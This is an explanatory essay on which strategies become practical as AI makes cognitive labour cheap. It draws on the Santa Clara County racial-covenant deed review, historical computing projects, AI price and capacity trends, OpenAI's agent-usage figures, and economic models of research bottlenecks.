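# Strategies that become practical when AI makes thinking cheap

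## What does it mean for cheap thinking to make a strategy practical?

Some projects stay undone, although everyone can see how to do them, because they need more reading, checking or reasoning than anyone will pay for. AI systems now do a growing share of this work for a small fraction of what it costs to have people do it, so some of these projects have become worth attempting. Whether a project is one of them depends on how much of its cost came from thinking.

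Property records in Santa Clara County, California, are a plain case. In the first half of the twentieth century many American deeds carried racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a house. The Supreme Court made the clauses unenforceable in 1948 and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but the words stayed in the files. A California law of 2021 told all 58 counties to find them and strike them out. Santa Clara County has 24 million property documents, which run to 84 million pages and go back to the 1850s. In late 2022 two members of staff tried simply reading. They got through 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants, according to StateScoop, a news site on government technology. At a minute a page, the whole collection would take 1.4 million hours. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, price that at $22.4 million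 on California's minimum wage of $16 an hour, or about 160 years for a single reader. (The 160 years assume a reader who never sleeps. On a working year of 2,000 hours it would be 700.)

Surani and colleagues, working with the county, took a language model, trained it further on sample deeds, and ran it over the 5.2 million pages from 1907 to 1978. The run took six days and cost $258, while doing the work by hand would have cost an estimated $1.4 million. On a test set of real deeds, the model raised no false alarms and missed about one covenant in a hundred. The county's lawyers still review every find before a record changes.

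Cognitive labour is work done by thinking, such as reading, reasoning, writing, coding and checking, whether people or machines do it. Machines do it using compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI models. The deed reader answered one narrow question about one page at a time, whereas an agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A proposed answer also needs a checker, which is the person, test or program that determines whether it is right. In Santa Clara the checkers are lawyers.

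### The idea in general form

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt write that "strategies that were once impractically labour-intensive may become viable" when people can buy skilled thinking in very large amounts at low cost. They call this condition "abundant cognition". Planning for it is one of the recommendations in their paper *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in March 2025 by the research group Forethought. The paper is about using AI to lower existential risk, the danger of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.

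They advise looking for approaches that scale, meaning approaches that keep improving as more thinking goes into them. They also advise using abundant thinking to get around other bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the result, so adding more of anything else helps little.

The deeds fit both halves. Reading more pages finds more covenants, right up to the last page. Searching every deed also gets around a shortage of homeowners who knew about the clause and cared enough to act on it. From 1999 to 2021, California left it to homeowners to petition for changes to their own deeds, and Santa Clara County received only a handful of requests.

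Forethought gives four examples of its own:

- **Updating a knowledge base:** run each new piece of information through a database of what an organisation knows, and flag the places where its strategy may need a serious rethink.
- **Exploring agreements:** go through a large range of possible deals, and work out what different coalitions would think of each.
- **Personal contact tracing:** process detailed information about each person in an epidemic, so that a tracing app can give advice that fits that person.
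- **Assessing changes to a model's weights:** estimate how each possible change to the numbers that determine an AI model's behaviour would affect its alignment (roughly, whether it does what people want), and choose among the changes on that basis.

Developers normally train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score on the training task. This involves no judgement about what else each adjustment might do to the model, and adding that judgement at every step would take a huge amount of thought.

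All four are sketches, with no estimates of their costs or benefits. The paper adds that some of today's work could therefore sensibly wait until it is cheaper.

### The threshold

The decision to attempt a strategy can take the form of an inequality. It is worth trying when

*V* > *h* × *p* + *C*

where *V* is the value of the result, *h* the number of hours of cognitive labour it needs, *p* the price of an hour, and *C* all the other costs: equipment, permissions, physical experiments, legal review.

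Suppose clean records are worth $2 million to the county. That figure is invented, as are the other costs below, but the 1.4 million hours and the $16 are real estimates. Now suppose the price of an hour falls a hundredfold.

| | Price of an hour | Labour | Other costs | Total | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small other costs, before | $16.00 | $22,400,000 | $200,000 | $22,600,000 | No |
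| Small other costs, after | $0.16 | $224,000 | $200,000 | $424,000 | Yes |
| Large other costs, before | $16.00 | $22,400,000 | $5,000,000 | $27,400,000 | No |
| Large other costs, after | $0.16 | $224,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,224,000 | No |

If the other costs are small, the total drops by a factor of 53, and a project that was clearly not worth doing becomes clearly worth doing. But if they are large, for example because the county first had to restore damaged microfiche by hand, the same fall in price cuts the total only about fivefold, and the project is still a bad idea. Another hundredfold fall would save about $222,000 more, which would not be enough to make the project worth doing.

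Rearranging the inequality gives the price of thinking below which a project is worth doing: *p* = (*V* − *C*) / *h*. This is about $1.29 an hour in the case with small other costs. In the other case it is negative, so the project wouldn't be worth doing even if thinking were free. A quick test for any proposed strategy is therefore to set the price of thinking to zero and check whether the result would still be worth the other costs.

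The formula is a simplification, because its terms affect each other. Cheap labour that makes mistakes can push up *C*, since somebody has to deal with the mistakes. Surani and colleagues also tried a plain keyword search on the deeds, which wrongly flagged people and streets called White and had a false-positive rate of 28.9%. A lawyer would have had to review each false positive. The trained model's accuracy matters more here than its low price. Only about one page in 220 held a covenant in the two-person pilot, so an accurate model leaves few pages for the expensive review.

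### Old work and new work

A fall in *p* also helps with work that already met the threshold. If a law firm has always read every contract in a merger and now has a model read them, it gets the same result, and its gain is what it saves on wages.

A newly viable strategy, by contrast, was possible before but needed too much cognitive labour to be worth attempting, so nobody was paying for that labour and there is no expense to save. The gain is the value of the result minus what it costs now. This is always smaller than the apparent saving in labour, because the project was by definition not worth its old cost. In the example with small other costs, the county gains about $1.6 million, while the apparent saving in labour is $22.2 million. The 86,500 person-hours that Surani and colleagues report are therefore a good measure of how impractical the job used to be, but they shouldn't be taken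 as a measure of what anybody gained.

New work of this sort takes three main forms. The first is exhaustive coverage, which means examining every item in a set instead of a sample or a shortlist. The deeds are one example. Another is Forethought's knowledge base, which tests each new fact against everything an organisation believes. People who can't examine everything rely on a substitute, such as a spot check or a keyword search, or they wait for complaints.

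Cheap thinking also makes it practical to try many times. An attempt with one chance in a hundred of success is rarely worth a week of a skilled person's time, but several hundred such attempts may well be worth a machine's time, provided that a checker can pick out the one that worked. If checking is slow and expensive, the cost has only moved from *h* × *p* into *C*. Searching through possible agreements and through possible weight changes both depend on fast, inexpensive checking.

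The third form is attending to each case individually. Institutions apply general rules largely because they cannot study every person, so everyone exposed to a disease gets the same advice. Individualized contact tracing replaces that rule with a separate analysis of each person's circumstances. The forms overlap (each homeowner also learns something about their own house from a search of every deed), but they fail in different ways: a search can miss items, a checker can pass a bad attempt, and personal advice can be wrong for someone whose case nobody else is examining.

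### Thought in bulk before AI

None of this had to wait for computers. In 1793 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a set of mathematical tables for the cadastre, the national land survey. The metric reform had divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so surveyors needed new trigonometric tables. De Prony's plan also included the logarithm of every whole number up to 200,000. (Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which made them the main labour-saving device of anyone who calculated for a living.)

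De Prony modelled his organisation on Adam Smith's account of a pin factory. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) reconstructs how it worked. A handful of leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. A second group calculated starting values and prepared sheets. It had seven or eight members who knew some higher mathematics, according to De Prony in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. A third, larger group filled in the sheets, which required only addition and subtraction.

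The method of differences made the last step so simple. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Finding the next square therefore takes two additions and no multiplication, since 9 + 2 = 11 and 25 + 11 = 36. With logarithms, no row of gaps is exactly constant, but taking gaps of gaps enough times produces a row that is nearly constant over a short stretch. The third group could therefore keep adding for perhaps 200 lines before it needed a new starting value from the second.

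Roegel thinks, based on the payrolls, that de Prony probably never had more than 20 or 25 computers, as people who did calculations were then called. De Prony later wrote of 150 to 200. The popular story that they were hairdressers who lost their work in the Revolution may be true of two or three.

To catch errors, separate teams did all the calculations twice and compared the results, but errors remained. The two manuscripts survive, and Roegel found that where one has a wrong value, the other almost always has the same wrong value. Apparently, when the two versions differed, someone redid one until they matched, which didn't guarantee that either was right. People working separately could also make the same mistake. Roegel quotes Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that de Prony had on many occasions seen three or more human computers, working separately, return the same wrong number.

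The calculations were finished by about mid-1796, but the full tables were never published. The printer had set 527 of roughly 1,000 planned pages when the collapse of France's paper money stopped the work. De Prony had solved the problem of *h* × *p*, but *C* still prevented publication.

The Mathematical Tables Project opened in New York in 1938 as a relief scheme of the Works Progress Administration, the federal agency that created jobs for people left unemployed by the Great Depression. At its peak it had a staff of about 450. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician who had been unable to find professional work, led the planning committee that turned each function into worksheets. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards agency that later absorbed part of the project, the committee divided the work so that most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied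 by a single digit, and one or two people did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and anyone with a mixed pair should hand the sheet to Group 2.

Roegel (2017) notes in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* that speed was not the main purpose, since the project existed partly to keep people busy. The hours of work therefore counted at least partly as a benefit in the inequality.

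Its checks were better than de Prony's because they did not rely on repetition alone. A separate group looked for errors, according to NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*. Roegel describes several further tests of the 1941 table of logarithms. The staff took differences between neighbouring entries, which should change smoothly, so that a wrong digit would stand out. They also added up entries in groups of ten. Two of the volumes held the same logarithms as the other two, shifted by a fixed amount, so corresponding sums had to differ by a known number. Finally, they compared most of the whole-number entries above 10,000 with an independently calculated table and found no errors in either. A mistake could get through only if it satisfied relations unrelated to how it was made.

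Galaxy Zoo recruited volunteers on the internet to classify galaxies. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which photographed about a quarter of the sky, had produced far more images of galaxies than astronomers could sort by eye into spirals and ellipticals (smooth, rounded galaxies without arms). Most astronomers used substitutes such as colour, since spirals tend to be bluer, and so misclassified red spirals and blue ellipticals. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) reports that about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of 893,212 objects, a mean of 38 for each galaxy. A volunteer saw one randomly chosen image at a time and pressed one of six buttons.

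To take part, volunteers had to sort more than 11 of 15 sample galaxies correctly. The team then gave more weight to people who usually agreed with the majority, and put a galaxy in its "clean" catalogue only if 80% of the weighted votes were for the same classification. Just over 300,000 galaxies met that standard, about a third of the total but ten times as many as in any earlier catalogue of this kind. The volunteers' results agreed with professional classifications more than 90% of the time in most comparisons. In one comparison, the volunteers and a professional disagreed about the direction of the spiral arms in ten galaxies, and a second look showed that the professional had made a mistake on all ten.

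If 38 volunteers share a bias, they can all agree on a wrong answer, as Lintott and colleagues point out. To check for this, they showed some of the images again in black and white, and others in mirror image. Removing the colour raised the share of votes for "elliptical" only from 55% to 56%, a difference small enough to ignore for most purposes. Mirroring an image reverses the direction in which a galaxy's arms wind, so the votes should have reversed too. They did not fully reverse, because volunteers had a significant bias towards seeing anticlockwise spirals, which more votes alone would not have revealed.

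Elsewhere in the United States, thousands of volunteers have searched property records for racial covenants, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by Stanford RegLab, the laboratory behind the Santa Clara project. RegLab calls this a good way to involve a community, but infeasible in places without such a base of volunteers.

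## How cheap and how plentiful is machine thinking now?

De Prony had to hire people to do his thinking, and Galaxy Zoo had to attract volunteers. Today anyone can buy thinking from an AI company by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes (roughly three-quarters of an English word). The price depends on the kind of thinking. A quick judgement about one page costs a small fraction of a cent, while an hour of work by a leading company's agents can cost as much as an hour of a professional's time. So the *p* in the threshold formula has no single value. The price of the cheap kind is also falling much faster than that of the expensive kind.

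### The price of a fixed level of ability

The cost of machine thinking has fallen most steeply for work of the same quality. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

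The price of a given level of ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected in a comment that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the decline may come from investor subsidies.

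Other methods give very different rates. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu tracked the price of the same product from month to month, as statistical agencies usually do, AI prices fell by only about 10% a year. But companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one instead, and this method misses the improvement. When Zhu adjusted for quality, the fall was about 52% a year, compared with the equivalent of 92% a year for Roodman and Bye.

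Much of that gap probably arises because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to get a result, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value. The choice of benchmarks also matters a lot. When Zhu dropped those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by two-thirds. The direction of the price trend is much better established than its speed.

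Zhu's third calculation counted the cost of a completed task instead of a token, and on that measure the price had stopped falling.

### Why the bill can rise while tokens get cheaper

An AI bill is the price per token, times the number of tokens each task uses, times the number of tasks. If the price per token halves but a newer model uses three times as many tokens because it reasons at length before answering, each task costs 50% more. Using four such agents on the same task would raise its cost to six times the original.

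Zhu found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate thought, raised token use faster than token prices fell. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than a tenth of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other agent work, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Within OpenAI, the median researcher produced over 50 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025.

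Buyers also move up to better models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on benchmarks has come only with more expensive models. Businesses seem willing to pay for them. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models tripled in seven months.

Savings are still available, though. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by Benjamin Dichter, uses measured costs per task to estimate that a fixed level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. People who still want last year's quality of work can get it very cheaply if they are willing to switch models. Most of the growth in spending comes from people who want better work, or more of it.

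### How much capacity there is

A low price is of limited use if there aren't enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay it. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (inference means running a trained model). Capacity grew faster because a chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching data from memory or exchanging it with other chips, and newer chips are better at both. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that counts these improvements alongside arithmetic speed.

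Li also estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on the best models, or nearly 2 billion on a cheap one (reported in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Running day and night, the agents on the best models would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. This compares only running time, and an agent may produce more in an hour than a person does, or nothing at all.

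Agents use up computing capacity quickly. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that they already account for most of the traffic on commercial AI systems. For an ordinary request, a model might read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. An agent deep in a task may read 128,000 tokens to write the same amount, because it has to read files and the record of its work so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses these figures to model demand and concludes that a shortage is likely soon if trends continue. The best models would then become more expensive, and users who weren't prepared to pay more would move to smaller ones. Because small models keep improving, the price of a given level of ability could keep falling even during the shortage.

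### What OpenAI's researchers get for their money

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of agents, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI estimates success rates by having an AI classifier judge how tasks turned out, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, the rates cover only tasks whose real outcome the company could establish. The November comparison uses an updated version of the method.

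EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

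These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, a much narrower category than research as a whole. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned over the summer which tasks agents often fail at and stopped delegating them, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the models. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would lower the success rate.

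The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. This was 62% more than in September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Over a year of 250 working days, those rates would come to $600,000 and $5.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are lower if its list prices include a margin.

Researchers appear to be getting both more agent time and more expensive agent time for the extra money. In mid-August, median spending was a little over $600 a day, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human one. By October there were 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Median spending roughly quadrupled while running time rose by a factor of 1.8, which suggests that an hour of agent time came to cost about twice as much.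 EconoTimes lists a shift to more expensive models among the possible reasons for OpenAI's higher spending.

The same figures give a rough minimum for the price of that hour. If a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260 a day. Divided over 5.7 workdays of eight hours, this is about $71 an hour.

To convert this into the price of an hour of human-equivalent work, we would also need to know how much human work an agent completes in an hour, failures included. At $71, an agent is a bargain if it finishes a three-hour job in 20 minutes, but not if it runs all afternoon and gets the job wrong, especially if a researcher then has to find the mistake. Zhu's finding about completed tasks comes closest to a direct answer for the market as a whole, and it suggests that the cost has been flat.

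The researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical. In interviews, staff also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output.

### Reading a million pages

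Bulk reading has very different economics. Suppose an organisation wants a model to read a million pages once and give a short verdict on each. A page of 500 words is about 700 tokens. With instructions added, the model might read 1,000 tokens a page and write 100, for a total of a billion tokens read and 100 million written.

Zhu cites an archived March 2025 list price of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At that price, reading a billion tokens costs $150 and writing 100 million costs $60, or $210 in all. Two other figures suggest that this total is about right for a small model today. The Santa Clara run cost roughly $50 per million pages, and a million questions at GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per exam question would cost $400.

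People reading at a minute a page would need 16,667 hours, which would cost about $267,000 at $16 an hour, the wage in the Santa Clara estimate. Human review of 1% of the output, or 10,000 pages, would add 500 hours and $25,000, assuming an expert takes three minutes a page and costs $50 an hour.

| Who reads | Cost per page | A million pages | Review of 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, short verdict | $0.0002 | $210 | $25,000 | $25,210 |
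| People at $16 an hour | $0.27 | $267,000 | $25,000 | $292,000 |
| Model using 30 cents of reasoning a page | $0.30 | $300,000 | $25,000 | $325,000 |

With the small model, review makes up 99% of the total cost. Halving the price of tokens would save $105, while halving the share of pages reviewed would save $12,500. The last row assumes 30 cents per page, which is what the o3 model cost per exam question in early 2025. At that price, using that much reasoning on every page costs more than the human readers would.

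Reviewing a random 1% of the pages is a good way to estimate how often a common error occurs. If the model gets one page in a hundred wrong, the reviewers will see about 100 mistakes in their 10,000 pages and know the error rate fairly precisely, though about 9,900 mistakes will remain in the pages they didn't review. A random sample is poor at detecting rare misses. With one covenant in every 220 pages, as in Santa Clara's pilot, the sample would contain about 45 covenants, and a model that misses one covenant in a hundred would most likely have missed none of those. Reviewing every page the model flags would take less than half the time and catch all the false alarms, but it would find none of the covenants the model missed.

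### What is cheap and what is expensive

Work that a small model can do in one pass is now very cheap. This includes sorting documents, pulling out names and dates, and answering the same narrow question about every item in a large collection. At a fiftieth of a cent a page, the cost of reading seldom decides whether such a project goes ahead, and the number of results a person has to look at matters far more.

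Extended reasoning about each item is affordable for a moderate number of items. At thirty cents per item, reasoning about a thousand contracts costs $300, which is negligible for most law firms, but reasoning about a million pages costs $300,000, as much as a large team of clerks.

The best agents can attempt long tasks, but they are expensive and often fail. At OpenAI, agents that cost more than $71 an hour at list prices complete fewer than half of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Results may be worse outside the laboratories. When Kelly Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard the group sets for its employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

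A task that costs $1,000 for AI to do today may cost about $13 in a year if the price keeps falling at the rate Roodman and Bye measured for newly reached levels of AI ability.

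## Which bottlenecks does cheap thinking remove, and which does it leave?

Cheaper thinking doesn't speed up a task that is waiting for cells to grow or for an official to sign a form. The threshold formula includes all such obstacles in *C*, the costs that remain when thinking is free. But these obstacles differ a lot, and enough thinking can shrink some of them.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tried to sort these bottlenecks by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much an extra unit of thinking adds when everything else stays the same. The idea comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help.

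### Amodei's five limits

Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed that five things would still hold them back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days or weeks to culture, animal experiments take months, and many experiments have to happen in sequence because each builds on the last.
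- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have no shortage of theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- People impose constraints, including the rules for clinical trials, other laws, and their own reluctance to change their habits.
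- Physical law sets limits that nobody can break. A computer has to use some minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as greater intelligence makes it possible to work around them. For example, researchers might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, which would cut the wait from months to days or weeks. Sometimes a calculation can replace a measurement. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Without such a prediction, biologists have to work out the shape with laboratory instruments.

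In other cases, what was missing may have been thought. CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes, comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks discoveries of this kind could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. CRISPR is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because nobody counts the bacterial oddities that led nowhere, and it often takes experiments to tell which ones are useful.

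In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought Amodei too cautious and doubted that anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be worked around. Neither Amodei nor the reader says how much a given bottleneck slows progress, so it is hard to tell which are minor delays and which are serious barriers.

### How slow steps hold back fast ones

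Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, took up Amodei's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of steps, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up the results, and assumes that a project needs all of them. The effect of AI then depends on the fraction of steps that machines can do (the automation share), how productive the machines are at those steps, and how badly a slow step holds back the rest (the strength of the bottlenecks). Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, and a lab uses one for a step only when that costs no more than having a person do it.

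The rate of progress is a kind of average over the steps:

progress = *k* × (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

Here *r* is the output at each step, *k* stands for everything else, and θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks by determining which kind of average is used. Suppose two equally important steps each have an output of 1, and machines then transform one of them.

| θ | Kind of average | Result if one step gets 100 times better | Result if it gets infinitely better |
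|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The lowest value | 1 | 1 |

Benjamin Jones does most of his calculations with the harmonic mean, which lies between having no ceiling and having the slowest step decide everything. The harmonic mean also describes Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a program takes ten hours and extra processors can help with only nine of them, the remaining hour limits the program to running ten times as fast, however many processors are added. The times of the steps add up, and speed is the inverse of time, so the speed of the whole is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

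Research may not work like a computer program. Benjamin Jones's best direct evidence comes from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they measured what happened when the people on a team varied, which may be a poor guide to what happens when the machines do.

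He also asks, as an informal test, whether progress exploded the last time an important step became vastly faster. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, which transformed one step in drug design without greatly speeding up the whole process.

### Where the ceilings come from

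A worked example gives the same results as his algebra. About two-thirds of research spending goes to labour, according to US and OECD statistics, so the example uses a lab that spends $2 million a year on people and $1 million on machines. Its project takes 36 months. In the harmonic case, when a lab divides its money optimally, each step's share of the time equals its share of the money. (If a unit of output at some step costs *c*, the best plan makes both the time and the spending at that step proportional to √*c*.) The machine steps therefore take 12 months and the human steps 24.

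If the machines were infinitely good, their 12 months would vanish, leaving 24. The lab could also spend its $1 million for machines on the human steps, raising their budget to $3 million, 1.5 times what it was. If that made the human steps 1.5 times as fast, the work would take 16 months instead of 36, a 2.25-fold speedup.

If machines account for a share *s* of spending, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *s*)². If AI also takes over a fraction *a* of the human steps, the ceiling rises to 1/[(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)]².

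| Human steps that AI takes over | Time left, money not moved | Speed-up | Time left, money moved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1.5× | 16 months | 2.25× |
| 25% | 18 months | 2× | 9 months | 4× |
| 50% | 12 months | 3× | 4 months | 9× |
| 90% | 2.4 months | 15× | About 5 days | 225× |

Benjamin Jones reports the figures 2.25, 4 and 225. They are upper bounds because they assume that AI is infinitely good at whatever it does. They also assume that a lab can speed up the remaining steps by spending more on them. In the bottom row, the lab spends 15 times as much on those steps as before, and they go 15 times as fast. That might work for interviews, if the lab can hire more interviewers, but it won't work for a mouse that needs three months to grow old enough. If spending more can't speed up the remaining steps at all, the upper bound is 15 rather than 225.

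The lower figures may also be overestimates. AI does only some of the work attributed to machines, because a lab also pays for buildings, materials and electron microscopes. If AI does half of that work, infinitely good AI raises progress by only 44%.

Benjamin Jones then asks what a tenfold acceleration, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would require. AI would have to take over at least roughly half of the human steps, however good it was at those steps. Above that threshold, the productivity it needs falls quickly. An AI that takes over 60% of the human steps has to make the machine steps about 100 times as productive, while one that takes over 80% has to make them only about 10 times as productive. For most research groups, then, finding out which steps AI still can't do is more useful than waiting for it to get better at the steps it can.

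These are also immediate gains. The long-run effect on growth is smaller if ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which seems to be true of computer chips and of the economy as a whole. Faster research in a few fields also faces a second set of bottlenecks, because the economy needs progress in many areas and the slow ones limit overall growth. He calls this the "double bottleneck".

### Why infinite software adds only 2%

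Charles Jones, a Stanford economist with the same surname, reaches a more striking result for the economy as a whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test. He calls such steps "weak links", after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest one. (Weak links may also make the dangers arrive faster, since breaking one can be enough to do serious harm.)

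Software makes up about 2% of US output. If every task that software now does became infinitely productive, Jones's slides for a talk of the same title put the gain at just 2%. The full derivation is in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft that Charles Jones wrote with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Their formula for the new level of output, relative to the old one, is

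[1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is again the share of spending and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A σ of 1/2 corresponds exactly to a θ of −1, so this is the harmonic case again. The exponent is then 1, and 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02.

With the same bottlenecks, Benjamin Jones's formula would give 1/(1 − 0.02)², a gain of about 4%. The two results differ only in what happens to the resources freed by the infinitely good machines. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of every other task fixed in this exercise, so the money previously spent on software buys nothing new. Benjamin Jones lets that money buy more of the remaining steps, which adds one further factor of 1/(1 − *s*) for any value of σ.

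The better treatment depends on who is spending. A single lab can move its budget within a year and hire people at the going wage. In a whole economy, some of the people who write software would have to become nurses or builders, which takes longer and may never happen completely. The right figure for the economy is probably between the results of the two formulas. For software, the choice of formula hardly matters, because 2% and 4% are both small.

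It matters far more for larger shares of output. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. With their preferred σ of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in the harmonic case, output rises by 18%. If the people who did that work move to the remaining tasks, output rises by nearly 80%.

Both formulas undervalue newly viable strategies because they weight each task by what people spend on it now. Santa Clara County was spending almost nothing on reading old deeds, so a formula based on spending would have valued free reading at almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti experimented with a version in which people invent new kinds of goods, but left it out because it made the model much more complicated. Their 2% measures how much the economy would gain from doing what it already does with software, and leaves out anything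 people would do with software but have never been able to afford.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

Jones and Tonetti study how much of the past growth in American productivity came from automating tasks. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automating a task brings only a small gain at first, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a person. The benefit comes later, as machines keep getting better at the task.

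In one counterfactual, automation stops in 1950 and machines keep improving at their historical rate, but only at the tasks they already do. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 disappears, because the faster machines are still held up by the same slow human steps.

Computing doesn't seem to substitute easily for other things. If it did, businesses would presumably have spent a growing share of their money on it as transistors became far more numerous. Instead, the share of income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% of output in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

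The 87% estimate is less reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and mark when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1, and the argument that machines improved much faster than people loses most of its support. With stronger bottlenecks (a σ of 0.1), the 87% drops to 57%.

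For the future, the model adds a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas, which make more automation possible. The model is run twice.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, but it does mean that growth keeps accelerating until then.)

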